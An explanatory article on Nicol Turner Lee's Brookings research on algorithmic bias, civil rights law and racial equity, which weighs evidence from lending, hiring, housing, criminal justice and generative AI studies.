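# Nicol Turner Lee's Brookings research on AI, civil rights and racial equity

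## Who is Nicol Turner Lee, and what does she mean by algorithmic bias?

Nicol Turner Lee is a sociologist who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit research organization in Washington. Since 2018 she has written and testified about how people are affected when a computer model helps decide who gets a loan, a job, an apartment or bail. Her main concern is the effect on Black Americans and other communities of color. US civil rights law already governs many of these decisions, but Congress wrote most of it before the internet existed, and much of her work is about how that law applies to automated decisions.

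### Career and the AI Equity Lab

Turner Lee has a master's degree and a doctorate in sociology from Northwestern University, and she came to AI through work on internet access. According to her official Brookings biography, *Nicol Turner Lee*, she was the first person to run the Media and Technology Institute at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank concerned with Black Americans. There she developed the first national study of broadband adoption among minorities, which the Federal Communications Commission later cited in its National Broadband Plan. Before joining Brookings, she was also chief research and policy officer of the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council, which promotes minority participation in those industries.

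Her 2024 book, *Digitally Invisible*, argues that the internet is creating a new underclass. In one of its stories, a woman in Phoenix with stage-four breast cancer is in tears because she cannot get the library card she needs to check results from her doctor.

Turner Lee retold that story in a December 2024 talk, recorded in an uncorrected transcript, Brookings' *Why an equity lens is critical in the design and deployment* (2025). Someone had suggested to her that AI might have caught the cancer sooner. She answered that the clinical trials behind such models do not always include enough Black women, so the patient could lose out twice, by lacking both a connection and a screening tool that worked on her.

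The talk was mainly about the AI Equity Lab, through which she now does much of this work. She said she had sketched it on the back of a napkin the previous December, and she presented it to the public on February 29, 2024, in Brookings' *Introducing the AI Equity Lab and the path toward more inclusive tech* (2024). That probably explains why her biography dates the launch to 2023 and a later Lab paper dates it to 2024. Renee Cummings, a data science professor at the University of Virginia, co-directed it with her at the start.

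Brookings describes the Lab's aim as AI that is inclusive, ethical and nondiscriminatory, in the United States and in the Global South. Its staff publish research and hold workshops on criminal justice, education, health care, employment, housing, financial services, voting rights and workers' rights. They also planned a "Hidden Figures Repository", a directory of under-represented experts for journalists and officials to consult. The name recalls Katherine Johnson, the NASA mathematician whose work went largely unrecognized until she was very old. Turner Lee also had a practical reason for the directory. She recalled testifying to Congress or sitting on commissions at least nine times in one year, and thinking that she could not be the only person doing this work.

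She also defended the Lab's name. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and she told the audience she was unsure how the next administration would value equity. She said she would keep using the word, by which she meant that people whose lives and data feed AI systems should have a say in how developers build them. She said she did not mean it as a politicized concept.

By then the Lab had brought together more than 100 specialists in journalism, education, health care and criminal justice, and white papers on the first three were close to release. In the health paper, *Health and AI*, Turner Lee, Simmons and Crawford (2025) describe how 14 people, including clinicians, technologists and patient advocates, met online four times in September and October 2024. The group proposed that developers check the data behind health models for gaps, that under-represented patients take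 part from the design stage onward, and that public health workers help explain AI to the communities they serve. The group did not seek consensus, and the paper quotes members without naming them, so any one proposal may not be Turner Lee's own view, or even the view of most of the group.

In February 2026 the Lab turned to a rather different subject, control over Tribal data. *Avoiding the next digital divide* (Gray, Satterfield and colleagues, 2026), which Turner Lee co-wrote with three staff members of the American Indian Policy Institute, draws on a one-day conference with 200 attendees, most of them from or representing Tribal Nations. Its central idea is Tribal Digital Sovereignty, a Tribal Nation's authority to decide how others collect, store, use and share its data. One precedent it cites is the Havasupai Tribe's 2004 lawsuit over blood samples that Tribal citizens had given for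 a diabetes study and that researchers then used in unrelated genetic studies. The case ended in a settlement in the Tribe's favor. The harm was a loss of control over data, which can happen even if no model makes an unfair decision.

Turner Lee spoke about AI in health care several times in 2026. In March she opened a Catholic Health Association webinar series with a session on how hospitals and clinics use AI (CHA, *AI and Health Equity*, 2026). The NAACP published her endorsement of its white paper on AI in health care, which she praised for its attention to involving communities in design. Brookings and the NAACP then scheduled a joint discussion of AI and patient care for December 2, titled *Can AI build more shared power and trust in health* (Brookings, 2026). On December 4 she and two physicians were guests on Howard University's radio station, in a program about the role of AI in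 Black health (Fisher, *Health Care, AI and the Black Community*, 2026).

### What counts as bias

Turner Lee's definition of algorithmic bias comes from *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, a 2019 Brookings paper she wrote with Paul Resnick, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, and Genie Barton, who then ran the Better Business Bureau's Institute for Marketplace Trust. They drew on two roundtables with 40 participants from universities, companies and advocacy groups, but the recommendations are the three authors' own.

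An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions. In machine learning, a developer supplies training data, which are records of past cases with their correct answers, instead of writing the instructions for the decision. A program then looks for patterns that connect the facts of each case to its answer, and produces a model that the operator applies to new people. For example, a bank might supply ten years of loan records, each marked as repaid or not, and get back a model that scores new applicants.

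This procedure doesn't check whether the past decisions were fair. Suppose the bank's loan officers used to turn away creditworthy people from one neighborhood. The records then contain few repaid loans from there, so the model has little data on how reliably those people would have paid.

The 2019 Brookings paper defines an algorithm's outcomes as biased when they are "systematically less favorable to individuals within a particular group" and no relevant difference between the groups justifies the harm. This definition does not require intent. It also covers groups without legal protection, and the paper gives the example of a college worried that its admissions algorithm shuts out rural or lower-income applicants.

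Anyone with the data can test the first half of the definition by comparing how a model treats different groups. The second half is much harder to test, because someone has to decide which differences are relevant. Solon Barocas, a Cornell researcher at the roundtables, asked whether a model is fair if it is very accurate but still produces unequal outcomes. Comparing error rates instead of outcomes does not solve the problem, since there are several kinds of error and in general a model cannot equalize all of them between groups at once. Turner Lee and her co-authors accept this and call fairness "a human, not a mathematical, determination", which means that two people can apply their definition to the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

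### How bias gets into a model

Bias can enter at any stage of a project, including when someone decides what the model should predict. The three authors concentrate on the data. They name two main causes, past prejudice and unrepresentative samples, and also explain proxies and feedback loops.

Past prejudice is the simplest case. If police arrest Black people more often than white people who behave the same way, arrest records will show a racial difference that comes from policing. A model trained on those records cannot distinguish this from a difference in behavior, so it will rate Black defendants as riskier. A judge who relies on the score will repeat the original unfairness.

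Unrepresentative data can do harm even when the records contain no prejudiced decisions. If few of the examples come from a particular group, a model has less chance to learn the patterns that matter for that group and makes more mistakes about its members. Turner Lee and her coauthors largely attribute the poor performance of some facial analysis software on darker-skinned women to this problem. Turner Lee has also argued that the samples are often skewed because the programmers who assemble them are too much alike. That is plausible, but the paper's support for it is her own congressional testimony, and a comparison of diverse and uniform teams would be a better test.

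Having too many examples of a group can also be a problem. The 2019 Brookings paper cites Georgetown researchers who estimated that police facial recognition networks held the faces of 117 million American adults, with African Americans over-represented because the networks draw on mug shots. If each comparison has a probability *p* of producing a false match, a group with *n* faces in the database can expect about *n* × *p* false matches per search. Doubling *n* doubles the expected false matches, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. More accurate software would lower *p*, but the group with more faces on file would still bear more of the remaining risk. This risk comes from the database that police search, which may differ from the data used to train the model, although the paper treats the two together.

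Hiding race from a model often fails to prevent bias, because other data can serve as a proxy, or stand-in, for race. The paper's main example is Amazon's same-day delivery service. Amazon chose neighborhoods based on whether the zip code had enough members of Prime, its subscription program, was near a warehouse, and had enough people willing to deliver there. Race was not among the criteria, but because American neighborhoods are segregated, the criteria together excluded poor, predominantly Black areas, much as using race itself might have.

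The Amazon example shows that a decision can follow racial lines with no racial input. Whether the decision was biased depends on the second half of the definition, which asks if a relevant difference justifies the unequal treatment. Amazon could reply that the number of paying members nearby is such a difference, and Turner Lee and her co-authors acknowledge that the criteria fitted the company's profitability model. They still conclude that the results discriminated against the residents who were left out, without explaining why the commercial reason was not good enough. A reader who thinks profit is an adequate reason will consider the outcome unequal but not biased.

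Proxies can be subtler than a zip code. A job-matching model with no gender field may still infer gender from names, and so score two otherwise identical résumés differently if one is Mary's and the other Mark's. In her 2024 Brookings commentary, Turner Lee calls such inferences "backdoors for algorithmic discrimination". Hiding a trait can also cause unfairness. Research the authors cite found that women in many jurisdictions reoffend less often than men with otherwise similar risk factors. A risk score that ignores gender will therefore overstate the danger from women, and judges may keep some women in jail who are no riskier than the men they release. Checking for bias also requires knowing who belongs to which group, so a company that collects no data on race will struggle to tell whether its model disadvantages anyone by race.

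A feedback loop makes an existing bias worse after a model is in use. Turner Lee and her co-authors give the example of credit card advertising. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, had found that ads for higher-interest cards went to people whom the computer inferred to be Black, even when their backgrounds resembled those of white users. In one demonstration, these ads kept appearing on a website celebrating the centennial of a Black fraternity. If a visitor clicks on one, the system records the click as interest and shows more of the same. It seldom or never shows the visitor a cheaper card, so it collects little or no evidence that the visitor would have preferred one, and each new click seems to confirm the original guess.

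Sweeney's research supports the first part of this account, the unequal targeting. The authors present the rest as a possibility, based on their reasoning about what such a system would do next. This is a sound description of how a system that learns only from the choices it offers can go wrong, but they don't measure how often that happens or how much it harms the people affected.

### Where the law comes in

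US discrimination law protects groups defined by traits such as race or sex, known as protected classes. It recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a landlord turns away Black tenants. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice burdens a protected class more heavily without adequate justification, regardless of intent. In the classic case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the company required intelligence tests and high school diplomas, which favored white applicants, and the Supreme Court found that neither requirement was related to job performance.

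Three federal statutes matter most for the decisions that Turner Lee writes about:

- The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race or sex in hiring, promoting and firing.
- The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination against protected classes in selling, renting or financing homes, and in related transactions.
- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants, in any credit transaction, on the basis of protected characteristics.

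The definition of bias in the 2019 Brookings paper resembles disparate impact, with "no relevant difference" in place of "no adequate justification". Turner Lee and her coauthors meant it to cover disparate treatment too, but they warn in a footnote that "the legal definitions were not designed with AI in mind." A model can learn to treat similar people differently without anyone choosing this, which is hard to describe as a person acting because of someone's race.

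The two examples also show that the laws' coverage is uneven. Same-day delivery is not a job, a home or a loan, so none of the three prohibitions above clearly covers Amazon's map. The credit card advertisements are closer to being covered, but the credit statute protects applicants, and people who don't see the cheaper card won't apply for it. Turner Lee and her co-authors wanted Congress to clarify how existing laws apply to such cases, and in the meantime asked companies to check their algorithms for bias before using them.

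## What evidence does she give of harm to communities of color?

Turner Lee draws her cases from lending, hiring, housing and policing, and more recently from generative AI. Many document a racial gap, for example in who gets a loan. Showing that an algorithm caused the gap requires more evidence, usually from a comparison, such as submitting the same application under two different names or checking how loan officers and software judge similar applicants. Some, but not all, of her cases include such a comparison.

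### Lending

In June 2019 Turner Lee told a House task force on AI that lenders had rejected 19.3 percent of Black applicants and 7.9 percent of white applicants for home loans in 2017. Her written statement, *Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2019), gives no source for these figures, but they are close to official ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reports 19.2 and 7.8 percent for conventional home-purchase loans, which no federal agency insures or guarantees. In 2017 federal agencies backed about 65 percent of home-purchase mortgages to Black borrowers, compared with 33 percent of those to white borrowers. Across all home-purchase loans, the denial rates were 18.4 and 8.8 percent, a somewhat smaller gap.

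This gap doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms. The CFPB warned that comparisons from the 2017 data "cannot take into account potential differences in risk characteristics" between groups, and the records didn't separate decisions by people from decisions by software. Turner Lee used the figures as background, along with data showing that 17 percent of Black households had no bank account, compared with 3 percent of white households. She worried that lenders were acquiring new ways to sort people. She cited her Brookings colleague Aaron Klein, who had suggested that a credit model could use an applicant's type of computer or where the applicant buys clothes. Using such data could plausibly carry old inequalities into new systems, but her figures don't measure that effect.

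Estimates of the racial gap in mortgage denials among applicants of similar risk depend on the data researchers have. Garcia and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, analyzed more than 30 million home-purchase applications from 2018 to 2024. After they controlled for the lender and the applicant's finances, Black applicants were still 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied than white applicants. But their public records left out credit scores. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used the confidential records for 2018 and 2019 and found that the average Black applicant's score was more than 40 points below the average white applicant's. Once they included scores and other risk factors, the gap in denials fell to about 2 percentage points. A landmark study of lending in the early 1990s, with similarly detailed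 data, had found a gap of about 8.

Even those 2 points may overstate unequal treatment, because the gap was close to zero at the least strict lenders, which suggests that stricter lenders were reacting to risks missing from the data. However, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) also controlled for creditworthiness in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* and concluded that the remaining gaps in approval and price were smaller but still "economically meaningful".

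Bhutta and colleagues also had the recommendations made by the government's automated underwriting programs. These programs can't use race or neighborhood, yet they recommended approval less often for Black applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and more debt. Whether this counts as bias under Turner Lee's definition depends on whether a credit score is a relevant difference. The economists treat it as one, but note that some of the difference in scores may come from discrimination elsewhere, such as the job market.

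Replacing loan officers with software may have made approvals fairer. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarizes Robert Bartlett and colleagues' study of loans from 2009 to 2015. When two applicants were otherwise similar, a lender who dealt with them in person was about 6 percent more likely to turn down the one from a minority group. Algorithmic lenders turned both down equally often. Minority borrowers paid more with both kinds of lender. Bhutta and colleagues object that Bartlett's estimates of denial gaps don't account for credit scores, so differences in credit risk could explain some of what looks like prejudice among loan officers.

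More sophisticated models can also widen racial gaps. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes work by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, who replaced a traditional mortgage model with a machine-learning one and found larger racial disparities, mostly because the new model was flexible enough to find patterns that the old one missed. Bhutta and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that such models could slightly reduce gaps in denials. Both descriptions are accurate, because approvals became slightly more equal in Fuster's simulation while interest rates became less equal.

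An audit with unusually complete data found racial bias in the opposite direction from the one Turner Lee fears. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans from 2019 that an online lender's software had approved and priced without human involvement. It compared returns across groups, on the reasoning that they should be about equal if the lender prices every loan correctly for its risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent, so Black borrowers were getting relatively cheap loans for their risk. Loans to women earned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent, so women were getting relatively expensive ones.

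The researchers then built their own risk model from the lender's data. It underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, but it would have cut approvals for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. It would also have been illegal, as disparate treatment. The audit covers one lender's prices, and it can't detect creditworthy people whom the lender turned away. The researchers also had to estimate each borrower's race, because the lender isn't allowed to ask for it.

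In September 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Turner Lee cited a settlement between Massachusetts and Earnest Operations, a student loan company (*Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, 2025). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office describes the state's allegations in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. The state also alleged that Earnest hadn't tested its models for disparate impact, and that it automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

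The Earnest case links the alleged harm to a specific input in the algorithm, so it is evidence about the algorithm and not only of a disparity. But the announcement doesn't give the size of the disparity, and because Earnest settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The company agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule.

### Hiring

Turner Lee's main hiring example in 2019 was a recruiting tool built by Amazon. According to the Brookings paper, engineers trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from white men, and it learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges and any résumé containing the word "women's". Amazon removed those terms but couldn't be sure the model wouldn't favor men in other ways, so it scrapped the tool. This is good evidence that a model can create a penalty nobody asked for. But the penalty was for gender, and the paper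 doesn't show that the tool also marked people down by race.

The paper's evidence on race and language came from Princeton researchers, who used software to measure associations among 2.2 million words. They found that European American names were more closely associated with pleasant words than African American names were. Aylin Caliskan led that research and later worked with Kyra Wilson at the University of Washington to test whether language models treat names on résumés similarly. Turner Lee cited their article in her 2025 testimony.

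In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added a name to each résumé, keeping the surname Williams and varying the first name to suggest a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. Three language models converted the résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers, which the researchers used to calculate how closely each résumé matched each job. They counted the closest 10 percent as selected and tested whether résumés with some groups' names were selected significantly more often than others.

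White names did better in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Men's names did better in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. Black men's names never did better than white men's. These percentages count a small advantage the same as a large one, so they don't mean that white applicants got 85 percent of the places. The article describes 27 tests, one for each model in each occupation, but 8.6 percent of 27 isn't a whole number, so the racial results must come from a different count.

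Since only the names changed, the models themselves produced the difference, but the reason is less clear. To reflect the US population, the researchers chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names, so a model that simply favors familiar names would give a similar result. Employers using such a model would still put Black applicants at a disadvantage, but the problem might require a different fix.

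The experiment also didn't test products that employers buy. The Tech Policy Lab's *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025) notes that the models weren't fine-tuned on domain-specific data. The work first appeared as *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), so the models are now several generations old.

### Housing

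Turner Lee's housing example is Facebook's advertising system. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported in 2017 that advertisers could hide ads for housing, jobs and credit from "ethnic affinity" groups, which consisted mostly of people of color. Turner Lee told Congress in 2019 that Facebook had ended the practice immediately, but the article in her footnote suggests otherwise. ProPublica had first reported the problem in 2016, and the article's headline says that Facebook was "(Still)" letting housing advertisers exclude users by race.

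With a filter like this, an advertiser decides to exclude a group and the software carries out the decision, which requires no machine learning. In the federal case that followed, the Department of Housing and Urban Development also alleged in March 2019 that Facebook's own algorithm for choosing who saw each ad could discriminate, even if the advertiser wanted a broad audience.

The Justice Department filed the case in June 2022 and settled it the same day. Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to retire a tool that looked for users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to reduce racial and gender differences between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it. As with Earnest, the settlement meant that no court decided whether the algorithm had broken the law, and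 the settlement did not establish how many people had missed out on a home.

### Criminal justice

Judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, in deciding whether to release people on bail. In 2016 ProPublica compared scores in Broward County, Florida, with what defendants did over the next two years. Among defendants who weren't charged with a new crime, about 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with about 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same high score went on to reoffend at almost the same rate, so a score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

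Both can be right. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50 and 20 percent, and a program flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of its flags are correct.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Total flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 80 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
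| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, as Northpointe would want. But someone in the first group who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to be flagged, which is ProPublica's complaint. In general, if *p* is the reoffending rate, *t* the share of reoffenders flagged and *v* the share of flags that are correct, the share of non-reoffenders flagged is *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*). If *p* differs between groups but *t* and *v* are equal, the share of non-reoffenders flagged must also differ, unless every flag is correct or the program flags no reoffenders.

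ProPublica's comparison concerns the algorithm's errors, not just a gap in who goes to jail. The Brookings paper goes further and says that the scores led to longer detention before trial. ProPublica's comparison of scores with later crimes doesn't establish that, because judges can depart from a score. Both sides also rely on police records to tell who reoffended, so uneven policing can distort either comparison.

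The arithmetic supports the view of Turner Lee and her co-authors that fairness is a human determination, because someone has to choose between the two standards and the arithmetic doesn't determine which is better. A wrongful flag can keep a defendant in jail for weeks, which is an argument for ProPublica's standard in bail decisions. But a judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone, which favors Northpointe's. Turner Lee and her co-authors ask for principles on which error rates to equalize in which situations, but they don't propose any for COMPAS.

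They also argue that COMPAS can't replace a judge's discretion. That may be true, but judges face the same trade-off, because the formula applies to anyone who divides defendants into risky and safe, with or without a computer. A judge's error rates are also usually harder to check than a program's.

Fairness can also conflict with accuracy. The paper cites research on COMPAS by Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues, who found that the decisions that best protect public safety penalize defendants of color. Meeting common definitions of fairness would mean releasing more high-risk defendants, and some of the resulting crime could occur in Black neighborhoods. Turner Lee and her co-authors advise developers to look first for changes that reduce disparities without making the model worse. This is sensible when missing data causes the disparity, because collecting more can improve both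 fairness and accuracy. It would not help in the example above, where the program is equally good at identifying reoffenders in both groups and the rates of wrongful flags differ because the reoffending rates differ.

Facial analysis is the paper's example of a problem that better data can fix. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They were wrong about 1 percent of the time for white men, but for darker-skinned women one program was wrong more than 20 percent of the time and the other two about 34 percent. IBM and Microsoft promised improvements. The paper also says the programs' overall error rates were below 1 percent. That figure fits lighter-skinned men, but it can't be the overall rate, because darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of Buolamwini's photographs and a 34 percent error rate for them would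 alone bring the overall rate to about 7 percent.

Police use facial recognition to match a face to an identity, which is a different task from guessing someone's gender. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested matching and found that many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, although results varied widely among programs. *Police surveillance and facial recognition*, a 2022 paper by Turner Lee and Caitlin Chin, places the technology within a longer history of police surveillance of communities of color and argues for stronger privacy protections. More accurate software would reduce wrongful arrests, but it would also make that surveillance more effective.

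### Generative AI

In a 2023 article, *How language gaps constrain generative AI development*, Turner Lee and Regina Ta argued that people who speak languages other than English may get less out of systems that write text, because these systems learn mostly from English. Turner Lee told Congress in her 2025 testimony that models often perform worse on non-English text, citing a 2023 report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, and show biases by race and gender, citing Wilson and Caliskan's résumé experiment. A language gap can harm immigrant communities, but it isn't a measure of racial bias, since it affects speakers of a language whatever their race.

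Donald Bowen and colleagues tested for racial bias more directly, according to their abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. They gave real mortgage applications to several commercial language models, changing only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. This is evidence that the models caused the difference. But the models were given each applicant's race, which lenders are not allowed to base decisions on, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model has to infer it.

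The news report *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) emphasizes that the remedy may be surprisingly simple. When the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions, the gap in approvals almost disappeared. Like the résumé experiment, this one used models that developers have since replaced, so it doesn't measure the size of the bias in current models.

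## Why did she come to doubt voluntary industry ethics?

In 2018 and 2019 Turner Lee expected companies to do much of the work of finding and fixing algorithmic bias. By 2022 she wrote that their efforts had produced no concrete change, and in 2025 she urged Congress not to weaken state laws on AI. She kept recommending diverse teams, audits and openness with the public throughout those years, but she came to trust companies less to do these things without outside pressure.

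### Her early trust in companies

Turner Lee's 2018 journal article, *Detecting racial bias in algorithms and machine learning*, distinguishes explicit bias from the unconscious assumptions that developers build into their products. She thought existing civil rights laws could deal with explicit bias, such as an advertiser deliberately excluding Black users. She thought more diverse workforces and public policies for detecting unconscious bias could help counter it. She wrote that the need for new regulation "should be further debated".

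In March 2019 Turner Lee told a House subcommittee that Congress might promote self-regulation, meaning checks that companies adopt voluntarily. In June she told the House task force on AI that Congress should promote it and sometimes reward it, perhaps with a "gold seal of approval" for companies that strictly followed good standards. Both times she cited Google's ban on ads for payday loans and Facebook's new rules against targeting ads by race as examples.

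Neither example is strong evidence that companies will check their own algorithms. Google's ban was a decision about which ads to accept, and Facebook changed its rules only after repeated press exposure.

Even then, she did not rely on companies alone. The first proposal in the 2019 Brookings paper was to update civil rights law. In both testimonies, she warned that the whole conversation could be "for naught" without accountability or further discussion.

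### The bias impact statement

The paper's main tool for companies is the bias impact statement, a list of questions to answer while designing an algorithm. Companies start by deciding which automated decisions need scrutiny. They ask who could be harmed and how badly, and look first at areas that civil rights law already covers, such as credit and housing. They also examine their own incentives and plan how to involve users and civil society groups.

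Suppose a lender is designing a tool that scores applicants for small loans from their bank records. Credit is a covered area, and someone wrongly refused might turn to a payday lender, so the tool needs scrutiny. One question in the template is "How will potential bias be detected?" The lender generally can't ask applicants their race, so it might estimate race from names and addresses and then compare approval rates. If the tool would approve 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, the Black approval rate is 75 percent of the white rate.

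The template also includes a question about the "threshold for measuring and correcting for bias," which the lender sets. If the lender picks 80 percent, a rule of thumb that US agencies use in hiring cases, the tool fails and the team has to look for the cause. The team might find that the tool counts overdraft fees, which do little to predict repayment, and that dropping them raises the Black approval rate to 51 percent, or 85 percent of the white rate. If the lender picks 70 percent, the original tool passes and nobody looks for a cause.

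Another question is whether civil society organizations have a role in the design. A consumer group might point out that people with irregular wages look riskier in bank records than they are. But the lender can also answer no and still complete the statement.

The AI Now Institute at New York University had proposed a more public process for government agencies, with notice to the people affected, a comment period and support for their right to challenge decisions. Turner Lee and her co-authors thought that process might lack enough forethought and oversight. Their own template raises questions earlier, but it doesn't require a company to show anyone the answers or penalize bad ones. It would help a lender that wants to avoid bias, but one that doesn't care could ignore it, although credit law would still apply.

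### Do diverse teams build fairer systems?

Several questions in the template concern what Turner Lee calls diversity-in-design, deliberately bringing people of different backgrounds into the work and checking how a product will affect different cultural groups. In 2018 she called the relationship between less diverse workforces and algorithmic bias "provocative" and said arguments about how bias arises were unsettled. In March 2019 she told Congress without qualification that less diverse workforces contribute to algorithmic bias.

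Her main evidence had hardly changed. Google's photo software had labeled two Black people as gorillas, and its developer said he hadn't anticipated how poorly it would handle darker-skinned faces. FaceApp, a photo-editing app, had lightened Black users' skin. Turner Lee argued that more diverse teams would have been more sensitive to these problems. That's plausible, but a uniform team could also have caught both errors by testing the software on enough photographs of Black people. She also pointed out that Joy Buolamwini, who exposed the errors in facial analysis software, is a Black woman. This single example suggests that researchers' experience affects what they think to test.

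Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested part of the claim in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020). They had about 400 AI engineers each build an algorithm to predict people's math performance, and randomly varied the engineers' training data and incentives, among other things. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar mistakes, so averaging across groups improved the predictions.

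This is evidence against expecting an individual programmer to write fairer code because of their background. It's less informative about teams, because the engineers built their algorithms separately and couldn't catch each other's oversights. A company that hired a more diverse staff but kept the same flawed data would probably still have a biased model. There is also a case for fairer hiring whether or not it reduces bias in algorithms. By the figures Turner Lee cited, Black and Hispanic people together held under 6 percent of jobs in programming and related occupations.

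### Audits and the Allegheny tool

Turner Lee and her co-authors also wanted operators to regularly audit their algorithms' data and decisions, and saw particular value in outside auditors. Their main example was the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced it in 2016 to help staff decide which child welfare reports to investigate. The tool uses more than 100 variables, including a family's contact with the welfare and criminal justice systems, to produce a score from 1 to 20. A high score means that officials are likely to remove the child from home within two years, or that someone is likely to report the family again.

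In her 2018 article, Turner Lee praised the county for owning its algorithm, which let staff update the code and track wrong predictions. At the time, New York City was setting up a task force to review its algorithms, but companies owned many of them and usually didn't give the city access to them.

The 2019 paper added that the county commissioned an independent evaluation and asked other experts whether the tool discriminated. Their 2017 findings showed that error rates differed by race. Among children with the highest scores, officials were less likely to remove white children than Black children from their homes. The county considered these findings when it rebuilt the tool, and began using the second version in November 2018.

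The result for high-scoring children could mean that the tool overstated the risk to white children, or that caseworkers and judges were quicker to break up Black families in similar circumstances. Comparing the tool's scores with removals can't show which explanation is right, because the tool predicts what officials and callers will do, not whether a child is being harmed.

Later research was more critical. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the tool's scores with staff decisions. Following the tool alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. Staff decisions reduced it to 9 percent. When the Associated Press reported on the research in April 2022, county officials called it hypothetical because staff could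 always override the tool. By September 2025, Turner Lee was citing the tool in testimony to Congress as an example of harm.

The county was right that the tool never decided alone. But the research implies that fairer results depended on employees being willing to disagree with it, which is a weak safeguard if they are busy or afraid of being blamed for a missed case.

This history isn't evidence against audits themselves. Outside reviewers found a problem in 2017, and the county responded. The later criticism also came from outsiders, who used data the county had given them. But the case doesn't show that a private company would be as open. Allegheny was a public agency that owned its tool and chose to give researchers access, while a lender or a seller of hiring software can usually refuse.

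### The companies behind the 2019 paper

Some of the companies covered by the 2019 recommendations also funded Brookings. The paper discloses that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft provided "general, unrestricted support", or money not tied to a particular project. Paul Resnick, one of Turner Lee's two co-authors, was a consultant to Facebook. Of the 40 participants in the roundtables behind the paper, four worked for Facebook and six for Google, Microsoft or LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

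The paper also includes a statement that donations did not influence the findings and that Resnick's views were his own. The text gives this some support, since Turner Lee and her co-authors criticize products from every donor except Google, and Amazon's recruiting tool and delivery map are among their most damaging examples. However, most of what they ask companies to do is voluntary, which suits companies that would rather avoid regulation. That is a reason to read the recommendations carefully, but it isn't evidence that the donors shaped them.

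### An Energy Star for algorithms

Turner Lee's next proposal gave outsiders a larger role. In "Mitigating Algorithmic Biases through Incentive-Based Rating Systems", a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, she wrote that companies had tried to regulate themselves and had failed to bring about concrete change. She proposed a rating modeled partly on Energy Star, the US government label for energy-efficient appliances. The idea resembles the gold seal of 2019. She later recalled that Genie Barton, her other co-author on that year's paper, had often asked for a similar seal for fair algorithms.

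She explained the plan at an October 2022 webinar she moderated, recorded in Brookings' *How Incentive-Based Rating Systems Can Mitigate Online Biases* (2022). Industry, government agencies, consumer groups and other associations would agree on standards for fair AI. A visible mark would then show people that an algorithm works without discriminating. She was concerned with systems that affect people's quality of life, such as those used in lending, hiring, education and health care, more than with movie recommendations.

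According to Brookings' *Can AI developers be incentivized to debias their algorithms?*, the chapter includes a checklist for developers and the companies that license their systems. It covers team diversity, data quality, transparency and user feedback. Developers and licensees would collect that feedback to learn when a system that worked in the lab was treating people unfairly in practice.

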